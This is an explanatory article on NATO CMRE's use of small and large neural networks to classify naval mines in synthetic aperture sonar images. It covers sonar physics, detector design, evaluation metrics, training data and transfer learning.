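# Machine learning for recognising naval mines in sonar images at NATO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation

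## Minehunting with underwater robots and sonar

The Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE) is a NATO research laboratory in La Spezia, Italy. Its staff work on underwater acoustics, oceanography, submarine detection and autonomous vehicles. One group has trained neural networks to find naval mines in sonar images taken by underwater robots. The networks are intended for mine countermeasures (MCM), in which navies find mines and remove or avoid them.

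The laboratory opened in 1959 to research anti-submarine warfare. According to CMRE's *Annual report 2025*, it is now an executive body of NATO's Science and Technology Organization, which works under the authority of the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's highest political body. It has no fixed budget and is funded by its customers. Revenue exceeded 35 million euros a year in 2023 and 2024, according to CMRE's *Financial Overview*, and more than 80% of annual revenue comes from one customer, Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that prepares the alliance's forces for future wars. This command also funds the mine programme.

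Samantha Dugelay, who managed that programme at the time, said in CMRE's *Biennial Report 2018-2019* (2020) that it aimed to "take the human completely out of the minefield". A squad of robots would travel over the horizon, survey the seabed, and plan and carry out the hunt as a team. Navies are still some way from this goal. Gosselin-Malo (2025) reported in *European navies test new drone tech for undersea operations* that people must still step in for some mine removals.

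The money and effort spent on minehunting make sense because cheap mines can disable expensive ships. In 1991 a Manta, an Italian seabed mine that costs a few tens of thousands of dollars, put the two-year-old, $2 billion cruiser USS Princeton out of the Gulf War. CMRE's *Autonomous Naval Mine Warfare* opens with this case. A Manta is 98 cm across and 47 cm high, according to the National Research Council's *Oceanography and Mine Warfare* (2000). Minehunters need sonar that can show an object of that size somewhere in many square kilometres of seabed.

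### The stages of a minehunt

Minehunting means locating and disposing of mines one at a time. In minesweeping, a ship or helicopter tows cables that cut moored mines loose, or devices that imitate a ship and set mines off. The US military's doctrine manual *JP 3-15* rates hunting as less risky for the searching force than sweeping, more thorough and more likely to find a given mine.

A hunt begins with detection, which shows only that something on the seabed stands out from its surroundings. Classification then determines whether the object resembles a mine in size and shape. If it does, it is called a mine-like contact (MILCO), though it may still turn out to be an oil drum. Identification establishes what the contact is, usually through a closer look with a camera, a short-range sonar or a diver. Neutralisation removes the danger. Navies use remote-controlled vehicles and explosives divers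 for this, and the US Navy also uses trained marine mammals.

A false alarm at detection only adds one more object to classify, but a false alarm at classification sends a vehicle or a diver across the minefield to look at a rock. An enemy can exploit this by laying empty barrels among the mines, and the National Research Council notes that on a rough seabed, already full of mine-like objects, a handful of real mines makes an effective minefield. Herman Lammers, a Dutch naval officer and director of NATO's mine warfare centre in Ostend, said in Marine Technology News' *Getting to the Bottom of the Navies' Mine Warfare Challenges* that "the more objects you detect, the more time you need". Delays in clearing mines can be serious. In 1950 about 3,000 mines off Wonsan, in Korea, kept a fleet of 250 ships waiting for more than a week while ten minesweepers tried to open a channel.

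A missed mine is more serious than a false alarm because later stages examine only the objects already on the list, so they cannot correct the error. Misses also accumulate. If detection, classification and identification each let through 95% of the mines that reach them, to take an illustrative figure, the hunt as a whole finds 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. About one mine in seven stays on the seabed in water that ships will then treat as searched. For this reason, NATO doctrine requires an estimate of the remaining risk as well as a list of the mines found.

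### How synthetic aperture sonar forms an image

CMRE's survey vehicle is MUSCLE ("Minehunting UUV for Shallow Water Covert Littoral Expeditions"), an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV), which is an uncrewed robot that carries out a mission without continuous remote control. Its sonar points sideways. Gerg and Williams (2018), in *Additional Representations for Improving Synthetic Aperture Sonar Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, report a centre frequency of 300 kHz, a bandwidth of 60 kHz, a nominal range of 140 m, a speed of 3.5 knots and a maximum water depth of 80 m.

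A sonar sends out a pulse of sound, called a ping, and times the echoes to find the distance to whatever reflected it. Two objects appear as separate if their distances from the sonar differ by at least c/(2B), where c is the speed of sound and B is the bandwidth, the spread of frequencies in the ping. With sound at 1,500 m/s and a bandwidth of 60 kHz, that is 1.25 cm.

Fine resolution is harder to achieve in the other direction, along the vehicle's track. A row of receivers of length L can separate directions about λ/L apart, where λ is the wavelength. At 300 kHz the wavelength is 5 mm, so an array 1.2 m long would blur details smaller than about 20 cm at a range of 50 m, and 58 cm at 140 m. At 140 m, the Manta would be less than twice as wide as the blur. A longer array would help, but one longer than a metre or two is difficult to fit on an AUV. Higher frequencies would also help, but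 they fade quickly in seawater. With ordinary side-scan sonar, a resolution of 10 cm limits the range to around 50 m even on high-end equipment, according to Hydro International's *Synthetic Aperture Sonar Challenges* (2008).

Synthetic aperture sonar (SAS) gets around the limit by using the vehicle's motion. The vehicle pings repeatedly as it moves, and software combines the echoes from many positions as if one very long array had received them all. For every point on the seabed, the software calculates how long the sound took to travel there and back at each position, shifts the recordings by those delays, and sums them. Echoes from that point reinforce each other, while echoes from elsewhere tend to cancel.

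The resolution that results does not depend on range, and Hansen, in *Introduction to Synthetic Aperture Sonar*, derives this in a few lines. A single receiver element of width d has a beam about λ/d wide, so a point at range R stays inside the beam while the vehicle travels a distance of about Rλ/d. That distance is the length of the synthetic array. Because transmitter and receiver both move, the array resolves Rλ divided by twice its own length:

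Rλ / (2 × Rλ/d) = d/2

The along-track resolution does not depend on range or wavelength. A distant point stays in the beam longer, so more pings reach it, which exactly makes up for the distance. Hansen lists a 300 kHz design with 36 elements in a 1.2 m array. Each element is about 3.3 cm wide, and the along-track resolution is about 1.7 cm at both 20 m and 140 m. This figure is theoretical, and poorly focused images fall short of it.

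The difficulty is focusing the image. At 140 m the synthetic array in this example is 21 m long, and a vehicle moving at 3.5 knots (1.8 m/s) takes nearly 12 seconds to cover it. Throughout that time the software must track the sonar's position to within a fraction of 5 mm, underwater, where GPS does not work. It does this mostly with the sonar data. The vehicle pings often enough that part of the array overlaps positions it occupied on the previous ping, and comparing the overlapping recordings shows how far the vehicle has moved. Errors in the assumed speed of sound, rough terrain and sideways drift all degrade the image. The quality of SAS images therefore varies from place to place within one mission, and any software that analyses them has to handle that variation.

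### Bright echo, dark shadow

A mine on the seabed sends back a strong echo from the side that faces the sonar, which appears in the image as a bright patch called the highlight. The mine also blocks sound from reaching the seabed behind it, so no echo returns from there and the image shows a dark area, called the acoustic shadow, that stretches away from the vehicle.

The shadow can be much larger than the object. For example, if the sonar is 10 m above a flat seabed, a Manta at a range of 70 m casts a shadow roughly 3.5 m long, just as a low sun casts long shadows. The shadow's outline gives information about the object's height and profile that the highlight alone may not. Hansen shows two sunken drums in the same SAS image, one with a deep shadow and the other with a weak, polluted one. Photographs later showed that the second drum was full of holes, which let the sound through.

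Shadows are not always visible in sonar images. In shallow water, echoes that bounce off the surface fill them in. Sand ripples also cast shadows, which can hide a mine. Where this happens, Dugelay, Williams and colleagues (2019) recommend a second pass from a different angle in *Enabling Autonomous Mine Countermeasures for the NATO Alliance*. Buried mines are a harder problem because high-frequency sonar images only the surface of the seabed and what lies on it. CMRE has been building a separate low-frequency sonar to image what lies beneath.

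### More seabed than people can look at

At 1.8 m/s, with a strip 140 m wide, MUSCLE images about 252 square metres of seabed every second. Over an hour that comes to 0.9 square kilometres on each side, ignoring gaps and overlap. (There is at least one gap, a blind strip directly beneath the vehicle.)

At a resolution of 1.25 cm by 1.7 cm, the 0.9 square kilometres that one side of the vehicle surveys in an hour contain more than four billion separate points. The same area holds about 36,000 squares of 5 m by 5 m, roughly the patch of seabed a person needs to see to judge a single object. Someone who spent one second on each square would need ten hours to check them all. Trained analysts are faster because they scroll through much larger images and skip empty sand, but the vehicle can survey for hours and a navy may send several.

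Gerg and Williams put the usual ratio of background to targets in synthetic aperture sonar (SAS) data at around 1,000 to 1. Searching this data suits automatic target recognition (ATR), software that finds possible targets in sensor data and scores how likely each is to be real.

ATR helps with timing as well as with the volume of images. More analysts ashore could in principle handle the volume, but if they have to wait for the vehicle to return before they see the images, no second robot can visit a contact until then, and the survey vehicle cannot change its plan in response to what the sonar detects. MUSCLE therefore carries a graphics processor that forms the images and runs the recognition software during the mission.

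### MUSCLE and BIONDo

MUSCLE, a torpedo-shaped Bluefin-21 vehicle 21 inches in diameter, does the wide search, detecting and classifying possible mines. During a mission it reports its position, status and possible targets to a control system at the surface, which can pass the targets on to another vehicle.

CMRE takes the closer look with BIONDo, a Sparus II robot small enough for two people to carry. CMRE began developing it in 2018 and tested it at sea the following year. It can hover, and instead of SAS it has a short-range, forward-looking sonar. Pailhas, Furfaro and colleagues (2023), in *Fully Automated MCM Missions with Heterogeneous Autonomous Assets During REP(MUS)22 and DYMS22*, list two settings for this sonar, 1.8 MHz with a range of up to 15 m and 3.0 MHz with a range of up to 5 m. These frequencies are six and ten times MUSCLE's. They allow a small instrument to capture fine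 detail, but it loses almost all of the range.

| | MUSCLE | BIONDo |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Wide search: detection and classification | Closer look: identification |
| Sonar | Side-looking SAS | Forward-looking acoustic camera |
| Frequency | 300 kHz | 1.8 or 3.0 MHz |
| Range | 140 m | 15 or 5 m |

Neither vehicle is suited to the other's work. BIONDo's sonar has a horizontal field of view of 30 degrees, so even at 15 m it covers a strip only about 8 m wide. That is wide enough for inspecting one contact but far too narrow for searching a shipping channel.

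It also makes the handover between the vehicles sensitive to position errors. If MUSCLE's estimate of a contact's position is off by several metres and BIONDo's navigation has drifted on the way there, the object may be outside the picture when BIONDo arrives, and BIONDo then has to search for it. The published figures leave the size of the drift unclear. Pailhas and colleagues put it at 0.04% of the distance travelled, but their example of 4 m over 1 km is ten times as much. The two vehicles worked as a pair off Portugal in September 2022. Dugelay and colleagues also list BIONDo as a stand-in for a neutralisation vehicle, but it carries no explosive charge, so CMRE's robotic chain ends at identification.

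### How to score the software

CMRE's recognition software works in two steps. First, a detector that needs little computation picks out parts of the sonar image worth examining and cuts a small image, or chip, around each one. In Gerg and Williams' data, a chip covers 5 m by 5 m. A classifier, here a neural network, then scores every chip. Some chips contain targets, and the rest contain clutter, meaning rocks, debris and other objects or seabed features that are not targets.

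Suppose a vehicle surveys a test area in which a navy has laid four dummy mines. The detector cuts out eight chips, three containing a dummy each and five containing clutter, and misses the fourth dummy. The classifier scores the chips with dummies 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the chips with clutter 0.6, 0.45, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

Someone now has to choose a threshold. At 0.5, the software reports two dummies and one false alarm, which is clutter reported as a target. The probability of detection, the share of targets found, is two out of three for the classifier but two out of four for the whole system, so a published figure means little unless the reader knows which one it describes. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 recovers the third dummy but adds a second false alarm, and no threshold recovers the fourth dummy.

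To compare classifiers without fixing a threshold, researchers often use the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random target above a random piece of clutter. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The example has 3 × 5 = 15 pairs of a target chip and a clutter chip. The target scores higher in 13 of them. In the other two, the dummy that scored 0.4 is paired with clutter that scored 0.6 and 0.45. The AUC is therefore 13/15, or about 0.87. This calculation leaves out the dummy that the detector missed.

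Gerg and Williams chose the AUC because it does not depend on the number of clutter chips per target, which allows fair comparisons between data sets. That number still matters to a navy, because it affects how many false alarms a classifier produces. Their detector had already reduced the ratio of clutter to targets from about 1,000:1 to about 10:1. A classifier that wrongly passes 1% of clutter produces about 10 false alarms for every 100 targets at the lower ratio and about 1,000 at the higher one, yet its AUC could be the same in both cases.

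## How CMRE's networks score a sonar image

The Mondrian detector cut the clutter in Gerg and Williams' data to about ten chips per target. CMRE's neural networks then score the remaining chips.

### The Mondrian detector

The detector looks for a highlight with a shadow behind it. It averages the echo strength over small patches of the image and compares the averages with thresholds, as Gips and Williams (2019) explain in *Through-the-sensor performance estimation of the Mondrian detection algorithm in sonar imagery*. One patch has to be bright enough to be a highlight, and another, usually larger, dark enough to be a shadow.

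Averaging matters because sonar images are so grainy that single pixels of empty sand are often very dark or very bright. Gips and Williams describe the highlight, shadow and background with gamma distributions, a family of curves for quantities that cannot be negative, and use them to calculate how often each test passes.

As an invented example, suppose the average echo from open sand is 1 and a patch must average less than 0.5 to count as shadow. If single pixels follow an exponential distribution, the simplest gamma distribution, about 39% of those on open sand fall below 0.5. The average of ten independent pixels falls below 0.5 only 3% of the time. Suppose also that echoes from the sea surface have partly filled in a mine's shadow, raising its true average to 0.6. That shadow passes the ten-pixel test only 33% of the time. Raising the threshold to 0.7 increases that to 73%, but 17%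 of the open sand then passes too.

Gips and Williams use such calculations to choose thresholds that give a preferred balance between misses and false alarms. Once the thresholds are fixed, the same calculations estimate the risk that the detector missed a mine in an image. If the risk is too high, the vehicle can image the area again.

It makes sense to set the thresholds so that plenty of clutter gets through, because the network can reject clutter later, but a mine missed at this step never reaches the network. *Deep Transfer Learning Across Targets and Sensors with Synthetic Aperture Sonar Data* (Williams, 2023) describes a later version, MondrianB, as "essentially an energy detector", meaning it responds mainly to strong echoes. This step may therefore miss a mine with a weak echo, however good the network is.

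### From chip to score

If an object passes the detector's tests, its chip goes to a convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies small learned filters across the image. Each filter is a grid of numbers, for example 3 by 3. The software lays the grid over one spot in the chip, multiplies each pixel by the number on top of it, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. Doing this at every spot produces a new image, called a channel, that is bright wherever the chip matches the filter's pattern. One filter may respond to edges between bright and dark areas, while another may respond to a pattern that is harder to name.

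The software then shrinks each channel by merging neighbouring pixels, a step called pooling, and applies more filters. After several rounds, only a few numbers remain. The last layer combines them into a single score from 0 (clutter) to 1 (target).

The network learns its filters in training, so nobody has to design them. Training starts from random numbers and compares the network's scores with the correct labels. Gerg and Williams used a standard penalty, which is −log(*p*) for a target with score *p* and −log(1 − *p*) for a piece of clutter with score *p*. The penalty is 0.11 for a target scored 0.9 and 2.3 for a target scored 0.1. The training software adjusts every number in the network slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this many times.

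With ten pieces of clutter for every target, a network could be right 91% of the time by calling everything clutter, so Gerg and Williams trained on equal numbers of both. Even if the network were perfectly calibrated, a score of 0.9 would therefore mean nine-to-one odds of a target only where targets and clutter were equally common. With ten pieces of clutter per target, the odds fall to 9 to 10, or a probability of about 47%. The score is useful for ranking contacts, but it isn't the probability that a contact is a mine.

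Gerg and Williams also examined what their network had learned by arranging the last layer's numbers according to the part of the chip each one applied to. The patterns they saw resembled a highlight beside a shadow, the same cue that Gips and Williams describe for the Mondrian detector.

### Networks with a few thousand parameters

The numbers that training adjusts are the network's parameters, and they are easy to count. Consider a layer that receives four channels and produces four, using filters of 3 by 3. Each filter needs nine numbers for each incoming channel, plus one constant:

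4 × (3 × 3 × 4 + 1) = 148

The number of parameters doesn't depend on the size of the image, because the same filter is applied everywhere. In *A study on modern deep learning detection algorithms for automatic target recognition* (2021), Steiniger, Groen and colleagues adapted a small CNN from a CMRE design. Its first layer has 68 parameters, the next three have 148 each, and the last has 5, for a total of 517. They compared it with YOLOv3, a standard network for finding objects in photographs, which has 61.5 million parameters. On an ordinary processor, the small network handled 44 images a second, while YOLOv3 took nearly five seconds per image.

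Other networks in this research are somewhat larger. The one Gerg and Williams tested had about 11,000 parameters. One that Williams later built at Penn State has 2,169 parameters and eight convolutional layers of four filters each.

CMRE's work on CNNs goes back to *Underwater target classification in synthetic aperture sonar imagery* (Williams, 2016). According to Dugelay and colleagues, the laboratory was the first in underwater mine countermeasures to use them. CMRE trained its networks from scratch on its own MUSCLE images, whereas most groups that followed started from much larger networks already trained on photographs.

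The main argument for small networks is that training data is scarce. In his 2023 paper, Williams says that the amount of data needed is proportional to the number of parameters. A network with too many parameters can overfit, meaning that it memorises its training chips, including their incidental details, and then fails on new ones. Gerg and Williams had 2,912 target chips to train on, and their network had about four parameters for each. A network with 60 million parameters would have had about 20,000 for each.

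A custom network can also take inputs that a network built for photographs doesn't accept. Sonar software usually keeps only the strength of the echoes and discards their phase, the point each wave has reached in its cycle. Gerg and Williams used both strength and phase to calculate the power spectral density, which describes how the image's energy is spread over coarse and fine patterns, and gave it to their network as a second input. The AUC rose slightly, from 0.984 to 0.988. A large network pretrained on photographs reached 0.989 in the same test without the second input.

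### The comparison with a human expert

The best-known result for the small networks comes from *On the Use of Tiny Convolutional Neural Networks for Human-Expert-Level Classification Performance* (Williams, 2021). Williams tested efficient CNNs on synthetic aperture sonar images collected at sea in varied environments and conditions. The networks matched, and sometimes surpassed, a human expert at classification, with a thousand to a million times fewer parameters than earlier networks in the literature. Williams describes the work as the first large-scale sonar classification study in which software compared favourably with a person.

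The result is good evidence that a small network can distinguish mines from rocks in these images. A small network is useful on a vehicle whose processor also has to form the images.

It is weaker evidence that software can replace the people who analyse sonar data. Experts differ, so a network that matches one might do worse than another. Classification is also only part of an analyst's job. Analysts must first find the objects in a survey, and they can take into account the surrounding seabed, an earlier pass from another angle, or which mines the enemy is known to lay.

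A network could outperform a human expert. People find some sonar images hard, so a network that only matches a person on them may still miss many targets that a better network could find.

### Larger networks at unseen locations

Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026), in *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, found a good deal of room for improvement. They had 500,000 chips from three locations with different seabeds and water conditions. They trained each network on two locations and tested it on the third, using each location as the test in turn. This is closer to a navy's situation than a test on familiar seabed.

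Moore and colleagues measure performance by average precision. They rank the chips by score, go down the list, note at each target what share of the chips so far are targets, and average those shares. In the earlier example with three dummy mines and five pieces of clutter, the dummies rank first, second and fifth, so average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5)/3, or 87 on a scale of 0 to 100. Unlike the AUC, average precision falls as clutter becomes more common. With ten times as much clutter, scored in the same way, the third dummy would rank 23rd and average precision would drop to 71, while the AUC would stay at 0.87. Moore and colleagues tested with about four pieces of clutter per target, so their scores are not comparable with Gerg and Williams' AUCs.

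The tiny CNN, from Williams's 2021 paper, scored 55.4. All fourteen large networks tested scored higher, and the best, the 58-million-parameter ResNeXt-152, scored 89.5.

Moore and colleagues explain this by double descent. As a network grows, its errors on new data first rise, as the theory of overfitting predicts. They start to fall again once the network has more parameters than the training data can determine. On this view, CMRE's worry about large networks was reasonable but outdated.

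Their own tables show that size is only part of the explanation. The large networks were also pretrained, starting with parameters from networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To reduce overfitting, Moore and colleagues also regularised them by shrinking the parameters slightly at each step, switching off random parts of the network during training, and altering the training images, for instance by zooming and rotating them.

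| Network | Parameters (millions) | From scratch, no regularisation | Pretrained on photographs | Pretrained and regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 | 23 | 57.6 | 74.8 | 79.9 |
| ResNeXt-152 | 58 | 53.2 | 71.4 | 89.5 |
| Swin-Base | 87 | 52.2 | 75.9 | 84.7 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 88 | 19.7 | 78.6 | 84.4 |
| ViT-Large | 303 | 54.0 | 63.0 | 67.1 |

Without pretraining or regularisation, the fourteen networks scored between 19.4 and 58.0, and only four beat the tiny CNN's 55.4. The larger ResNeXt scored lower than the smaller one both when trained from scratch and after pretraining, and scored higher only with regularisation. ViT-Large, the biggest network, did no better than a 22-million-parameter version of the same design, which scored 67.6.

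The choice of pretraining images also affected the score. For ResNet-50, another of the large networks, pretraining on ImageNet photographs raised it from 57.4 to 67.8, radar images to 65.7 and medical ultrasound to 62.8. Radar and ultrasound images look more like sonar, but Moore and colleagues suspect that ImageNet's size and variety matter more than this resemblance.

Moore and colleagues trained the tiny CNN under the same general scheme as the others, but do not compare its performance with and without pretraining. They also do not report results for a large network trained from scratch with regularisation. Without these comparisons, it is hard to say how much of the 34-point gap is due to size. They chose each network's settings by its average score on the same three test locations, which probably makes the scores somewhat too high.

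The study does not name the sonar or the organisation that collected the data, so 55.4 is not a measurement of CMRE's own system. Two locations also provide little variety for training a network from scratch; Gerg and Williams' training data came from eight naval exercises. Even so, the results seriously challenge CMRE's design. They are stronger evidence against training from scratch than against using small networks, since large networks without pretraining or regularisation were mostly no better.

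### Image quality and object type

An operator cannot tell from a single score whether the image was poor or what kind of object the network may have found, so in 2020 Thibaud Berthomier and colleagues at CMRE added outputs for image quality, target type and orientation. The version that Pailhas and colleagues describe gives each contact an overall score, a quality estimate and separate scores for four types: cylinder, truncated cone, wedge and miscellaneous.

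Extra outputs need not make a network much bigger. If the last layer combines four numbers into a score, another output that combines the same four adds only five parameters. The network may already represent much of the information the new outputs need. When Gerg and Williams plotted their network's internal representations of the chips, round objects, wedges and cylinders fell into different areas, although the network had been trained only to separate targets from clutter. Labelling takes more work, because someone has to supply the type, orientation or image quality for the training chips.

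A high score from a blurred patch is less reliable than the same score from a sharp one. An operator can therefore use the quality estimate to set aside contacts from poor images, at the risk of missing a mine among them. CMRE tried such a filter in the 2022 exercises and had fewer false alarms.

### Scoring the whole image at once

An earlier design by Berthomier, Williams and Dugelay (2019) applies networks already trained on chips to the full sonar image, without a separate detector that could miss mines. CMRE developed it with the French defence procurement agency and the French mine countermeasures programme.

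A network trained on small chips can score a larger image because its filters can run over an image of any size. Only the last layer expects a fixed number of inputs, and its calculation can be repeated at every position. Steiniger and colleagues, who adapted the method, trained their 517-parameter network on chips of 47 by 47 pixels, and it produced one score for each chip. When they fed it an image of 600 by 600 pixels, it produced a map of 35 by 35 scores. Each score is what a chip cut from that position would have received.

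Neighbouring positions overlap, so one mine produces several high scores. The software keeps the highest score, masks the area around it to discard the lower scores there, and moves on to the next highest. A larger mask removes more duplicates but can hide a second mine close to the first.

Steiniger and colleagues tested their version on 55 objects in side-scan sonar images of a lake. When a detection had to be within 1 m of the object to count as correct, the small network found 25.5% of the objects and the pretrained YOLOv3 found 89.0%. With a 2 m limit, they found 83.6% and 98.2%. The small network therefore had some trouble locating objects precisely, probably partly because the scores in its map are 16 pixels apart, or 1.6 m on the lake bed. It also produced many false alarms, mostly where rises or holes in the lake bed cast shadows. The training chips had included clutter from random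 places, but adding more did not help.

CMRE's version uses eight networks, and running all of them over every part of the image takes far more computing than scoring a few selected chips. It found more targets than the older detector in the 2022 exercises, but it ran only offline because MUSCLE's graphics processor could not run it in real time while also forming the images.

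## Scarce labelled data and performance in new conditions

CMRE trained its networks on images that MUSCLE collected at sea over about a decade. Every hour of survey adds images of clutter, but images of targets are much scarcer because someone usually has to lay dummy mines and send the vehicle past them.

### The MUSCLE dataset

Gerg and Williams used nearly 57,000 chips from thirteen naval exercises and split them by date.

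| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2008–2013 | 2014–2017 |
| Exercises | 8 | 5 |
| Targets | 2,912 | 1,627 |
| Clutter | 29,280 | 23,099 |
| Clutter per target | 10 | 14 |

Splitting by date was a sound choice. A survey vehicle can image the same dummy on several passes, and a random split would put some of those images in the training set and others in the test set. The network could then score well by recognising an object it had already seen. Splitting by date also matches how a navy would use the software, training it on past surveys and applying it to later ones.

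Each chip must be labelled as target or clutter. The organisers of an exercise can do this by comparing each chip's position with their list of where they laid the dummy mines, or a person can look at the chips and label them by eye. Williams used the second method for his 2023 study at Penn State and calls the result "operator truth". Gerg and Williams do not say how they labelled their chips.

Both methods introduce errors. If the vehicle's navigation has drifted, a position check may label a nearby rock as the target. A person may label a mine as clutter if the image is poor. Training on that label teaches the network to reject similar images, and a test with the same kind of labels counts the rejection as correct. Neither method produces a chip for a target the detector missed, so the dataset may leave out the hardest objects. CMRE's older detector missed most of the targets in the 2022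 exercises.

*Fast target detection in synthetic aperture sonar imagery* (2015) gives an idea of how rare targets are. It analysed nearly 30,000 images covering about 160 square kilometres of seabed. These contained just over 1,100 opportunities to detect a target, or about seven per square kilometre. There were probably fewer different objects, since one dummy can provide several opportunities.

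Dugelay and colleagues describe the MUSCLE database as in-house. The published papers give chip counts, network designs and results, so outsiders can build similar networks, but they cannot train them on the same images or check the labels. Gerg and Williams also used a proprietary method to compress the range of brightness in each image.

### Rare targets and false alarms

A hypothetical classifier that flags 95% of targets and 5% of clutter would raise about 1,546 true alarms and 1,155 false ones on Gerg and Williams' test chips, so 57% of its alarms would be real. At the raw ratio of 1,000 pieces of background per target, it would raise 50 false alarms for every 0.95 true ones, and under 2% would be real. To get back to 57%, it would have to flag only 0.07% of the background.

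The amount of clutter the detector lets through varies by location. The three locations in Moore and colleagues' study had similar numbers of targets but very different numbers of non-targets. The validation set, used to monitor training, had 159 non-targets per target. At that ratio, about 11% of the illustrative classifier's alarms would be targets.

The network trained on equal numbers of targets and clutter, so it saw the same targets many times. Gerg and Williams therefore varied them in two ways. They flipped chips along the vehicle's track, which imitates a sonar travelling in the opposite direction. Flipping them the other way would put the shadow between the sonar and the object, where it cannot occur. They also cropped the 5 m by 5 m chips to random 4 m by 4 m squares, so that the object was not always in the same place.

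Balanced sampling trains the network on a limited selection of the clutter, and a different selection might produce a different network. Averaging many networks would even out these differences, but training them all takes too long. Gerg and Williams instead switched off random parts of the network during training, which has a similar effect to averaging many smaller networks. None of these methods adds a new type of mine or a new seabed to the data.

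### From one exercise to another

Gerg and Williams compared seven input configurations. Only the two already described, adding the power spectrum and pretraining on photographs, did better than magnitude (the strength of the echoes) alone. Among the other four, the AUC was 0.814 for phase alone, 0.885 for the power spectrum alone, 0.984 for magnitude with phase, and 0.983 for all three together.

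The results for individual exercises, which the paper identifies only by codes, vary much more:

| Exercise | Share of test chips | Magnitude | Magnitude and power spectrum | Pretrained on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONM1 | 0.93% | 0.992 | 0.976 | 0.985 |
| GAM1 | 1.2% | 0.988 | 0.967 | 1.000 |
| TJM1 | 9.8% | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| NSM1 | 28% | 0.946 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| MAN2 | 60% | 0.981 | 0.983 | 0.986 |
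| All | 100% | 0.984 | 0.988 | 0.989 |

With magnitude alone, the network wrongly ranked 0.5% of target-clutter pairs in TJM1 and 5.4% in NSM1. The overall AUC of 0.984 does not show this difference. The power spectrum and pretraining helped most in NSM1, where they cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs to 1.9%. There was little room for improvement in the other exercises, and the power spectrum lowered the AUC in the two smallest. Those two results and the perfect score for GAM1 are less reliable because each exercise supplied only 200 to 300 chips.

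Gerg and Williams stopped training when the AUC on the test set had not reached a new high for twenty rounds. Because they used the test set to help select the networks as well as to evaluate them, the scores are probably somewhat too high. The overall differences between the best configurations are small enough for this to matter.

Gerg and Williams also plotted the internal representations of the network that received both magnitude and the power spectrum. The chips clustered by exercise, although the network had received no exercise labels. They suggest that it may have picked up the type of sediment, the texture of the bottom, or signal-processing settings that differed between exercises. The last possibility is the most worrying because, if targets were more common in exercises with a certain setting, the network could learn to treat that setting as a sign of a mine, a shortcut that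 would fail in the next exercise. The good result in NSM1 suggests that no such shortcut dominated, but five exercises are too few to rule it out.

### Reusing a trained network

Transfer learning starts from a network trained on other data and adjusts it with examples from the new task. It can work because many of the network's filters respond to edges, corners and other simple patterns that help to recognise almost anything.

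CMRE presented its first results in *Convolutional neural network transfer learning for underwater object classification* (2018). In *Transfer Learning with SAS-Image Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Underwater Target Classification* (2019), Williams adapted networks trained on mines to look for unexploded ordnance, such as old shells and bombs. The new images came from sonars with different frequencies and resolutions. The adapted networks did better than networks trained from scratch on the little ordnance data available. A project for SERDP-ESTCP, the US Defense Department's environmental research programmes, also found transfer feasible, and its small networks generalised well even to objects absent from their training data.

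Williams's 2023 study at Penn State tested how few new examples are enough to adapt a trained network. He trained his 2,169-parameter network on objects of three shapes, then adapted it to a fourth, a rectangular block. With 1,213 examples of the block, the adapted network and one trained from scratch performed about equally well, but the adapted one took a fifth of the training time. With only 50 examples, the adapted network was clearly better. The same pattern appeared when he adapted the network to a second sonar, although 50 examples gave worse results there than 1,200 did.

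This is encouraging for a navy that buys a new sonar or learns of a new mine, but a navy with only 50 examples in total would have few left over for working out when to stop training. The study avoids this problem because Williams reports the training time that gave the best AUC. With 50 examples of the block, that was only 300 steps, by which point the network had seen each example about 190 times. The two sonars also had roughly similar resolution, and Williams leaves open whether a network could be transferred between SAS and ordinary side-scan sonar.

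Networks can also be pretrained on photographs. In Moore and colleagues' tests at unseen locations, this raised the average precision of all fourteen large networks by between 0.1 and 59 points. Neither their study nor Williams's 2023 study compared pretraining on photographs with pretraining on images from another sonar.

### Simulated and altered images

Simulation could in principle supply images of any number of mines on any seabed. In *Understanding model fidelity for training synthetic aperture sonar image classifiers* (2024), Blanford and Williams examined how realistic such images are. They worked in air, where they could control the conditions, and moved a loudspeaker and four microphones along a 5 m track past plastic spheres about 10 cm wide, with a layer of plastic pellets as the background. They then simulated the same scenes and trained fourteen small networks to tell the real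 images from the simulated ones. An AUC of 0.5 would mean the networks could not tell them apart.

The networks were very good or perfect at spotting simulated spheres without a background, and they easily recognised most of the simulated backgrounds. The task became harder when Blanford and Williams combined simulated spheres with a real background, or real spheres with a simulated one, which suggests that a complicated scene can hide some faults in a simulation.

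Simulated images may be useful for training even if a network can tell them from real ones. The direct test is to train a classifier on simulated images and try it on real ones, which Blanford and Williams left for future work. Their combined scenes also lacked acoustic shadows, which mine recognition relies on heavily.

A cheaper option is to alter real images, which researchers call augmentation. *A Comparison of Data Augmentation Methods for Training Deep Neural Networks* (Moore, Vetaw and Malof, 2026) tested twelve alterations on about 37,000 chips, of which 1,660 showed targets, using two large networks pretrained on photographs. For one of the networks, Swin-Base, randomly enlarging or shrinking the chips raised average precision from 74.8 to 84.7. Adding three more alterations raised it only to 86.3.

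Their other network, ResNet-152, scored 29.6 without augmentation, 44.6 with the best single alteration and 28.0 with the four that had worked for Swin-Base. Each design may need its own alterations, or the ResNet may have trained badly, given its very low starting score. In Moore and colleagues' later study of unseen locations, the same two designs scored 75.9 and 74.4 after pretraining alone.

Moore, Vetaw and Malof also split their chips at random, so images from one survey could appear in both training and test data, which makes the study weak evidence about new conditions. The later study is better evidence because it held back whole locations for testing. Zooming still raised Swin-Base's score from 75.9 to 83.2, but another network, ConvNeXt-Base, gained less than half a point.

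### More data from more navies

In 2025 CMRE also ran SEPIEX25, a sea trial to gather new data for recognising mines with new sonar technologies. According to CMRE, 23 people from seven NATO countries joined its staff for the trial.

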